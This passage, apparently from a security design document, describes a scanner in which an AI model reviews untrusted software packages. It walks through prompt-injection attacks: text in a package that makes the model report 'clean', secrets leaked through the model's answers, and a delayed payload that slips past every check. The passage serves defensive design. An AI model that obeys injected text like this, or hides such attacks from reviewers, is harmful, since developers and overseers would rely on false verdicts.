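possible values, or about 20.6 bits of information. A random API key of 40 letters and digits contains about 238 bits, so an attacker who controlled the model's answers completely could reveal one in 12 answers. The reader should therefore have no secrets in its context, and no files from the company's own projects.

For the test run, a program installs and starts the package in a virtual machine that contains fake passwords. A simulated network records the addresses the package tries to reach, and the operator deletes the machine afterwards. Because no single verdict should be enough, the decision program releases the package only if all three checks completed and found nothing. It sends all other packages to a person. A separate job then fills in a report template.

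Suppose the package contains a script that steals passwords and text that gets the model to return "clean". The false answer doesn't affect the static check, which reports the installation script, or the test run, which records an attempt to send out the fake passwords, so the decision program holds the package. If the attacker instead hides the malicious code well enough to pass the static check and writes it to wait a month before acting, the package may pass all three checks and reach developers. Isolation doesn't prevent this, so the report should read "the scanner found no problem", not "the package is safe".

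An attacker could also cause a false alarm by getting a suspicious-looking comment accepted into an honest project. The scanner might then hold back the project's next security update until a person has looked at it.

The design makes the agent less useful because the model can't request a second file to check something suspicious, and the reviewer gets a line number without an explanation. The company could let the model write explanations for people, provided no other agent reads them. It also has to give its reviewers their own disposable machine. Otherwise a reviewer may open a held package on a laptop and ask an ordinary coding agent what is wrong with it, which is how Friendly Fire began.
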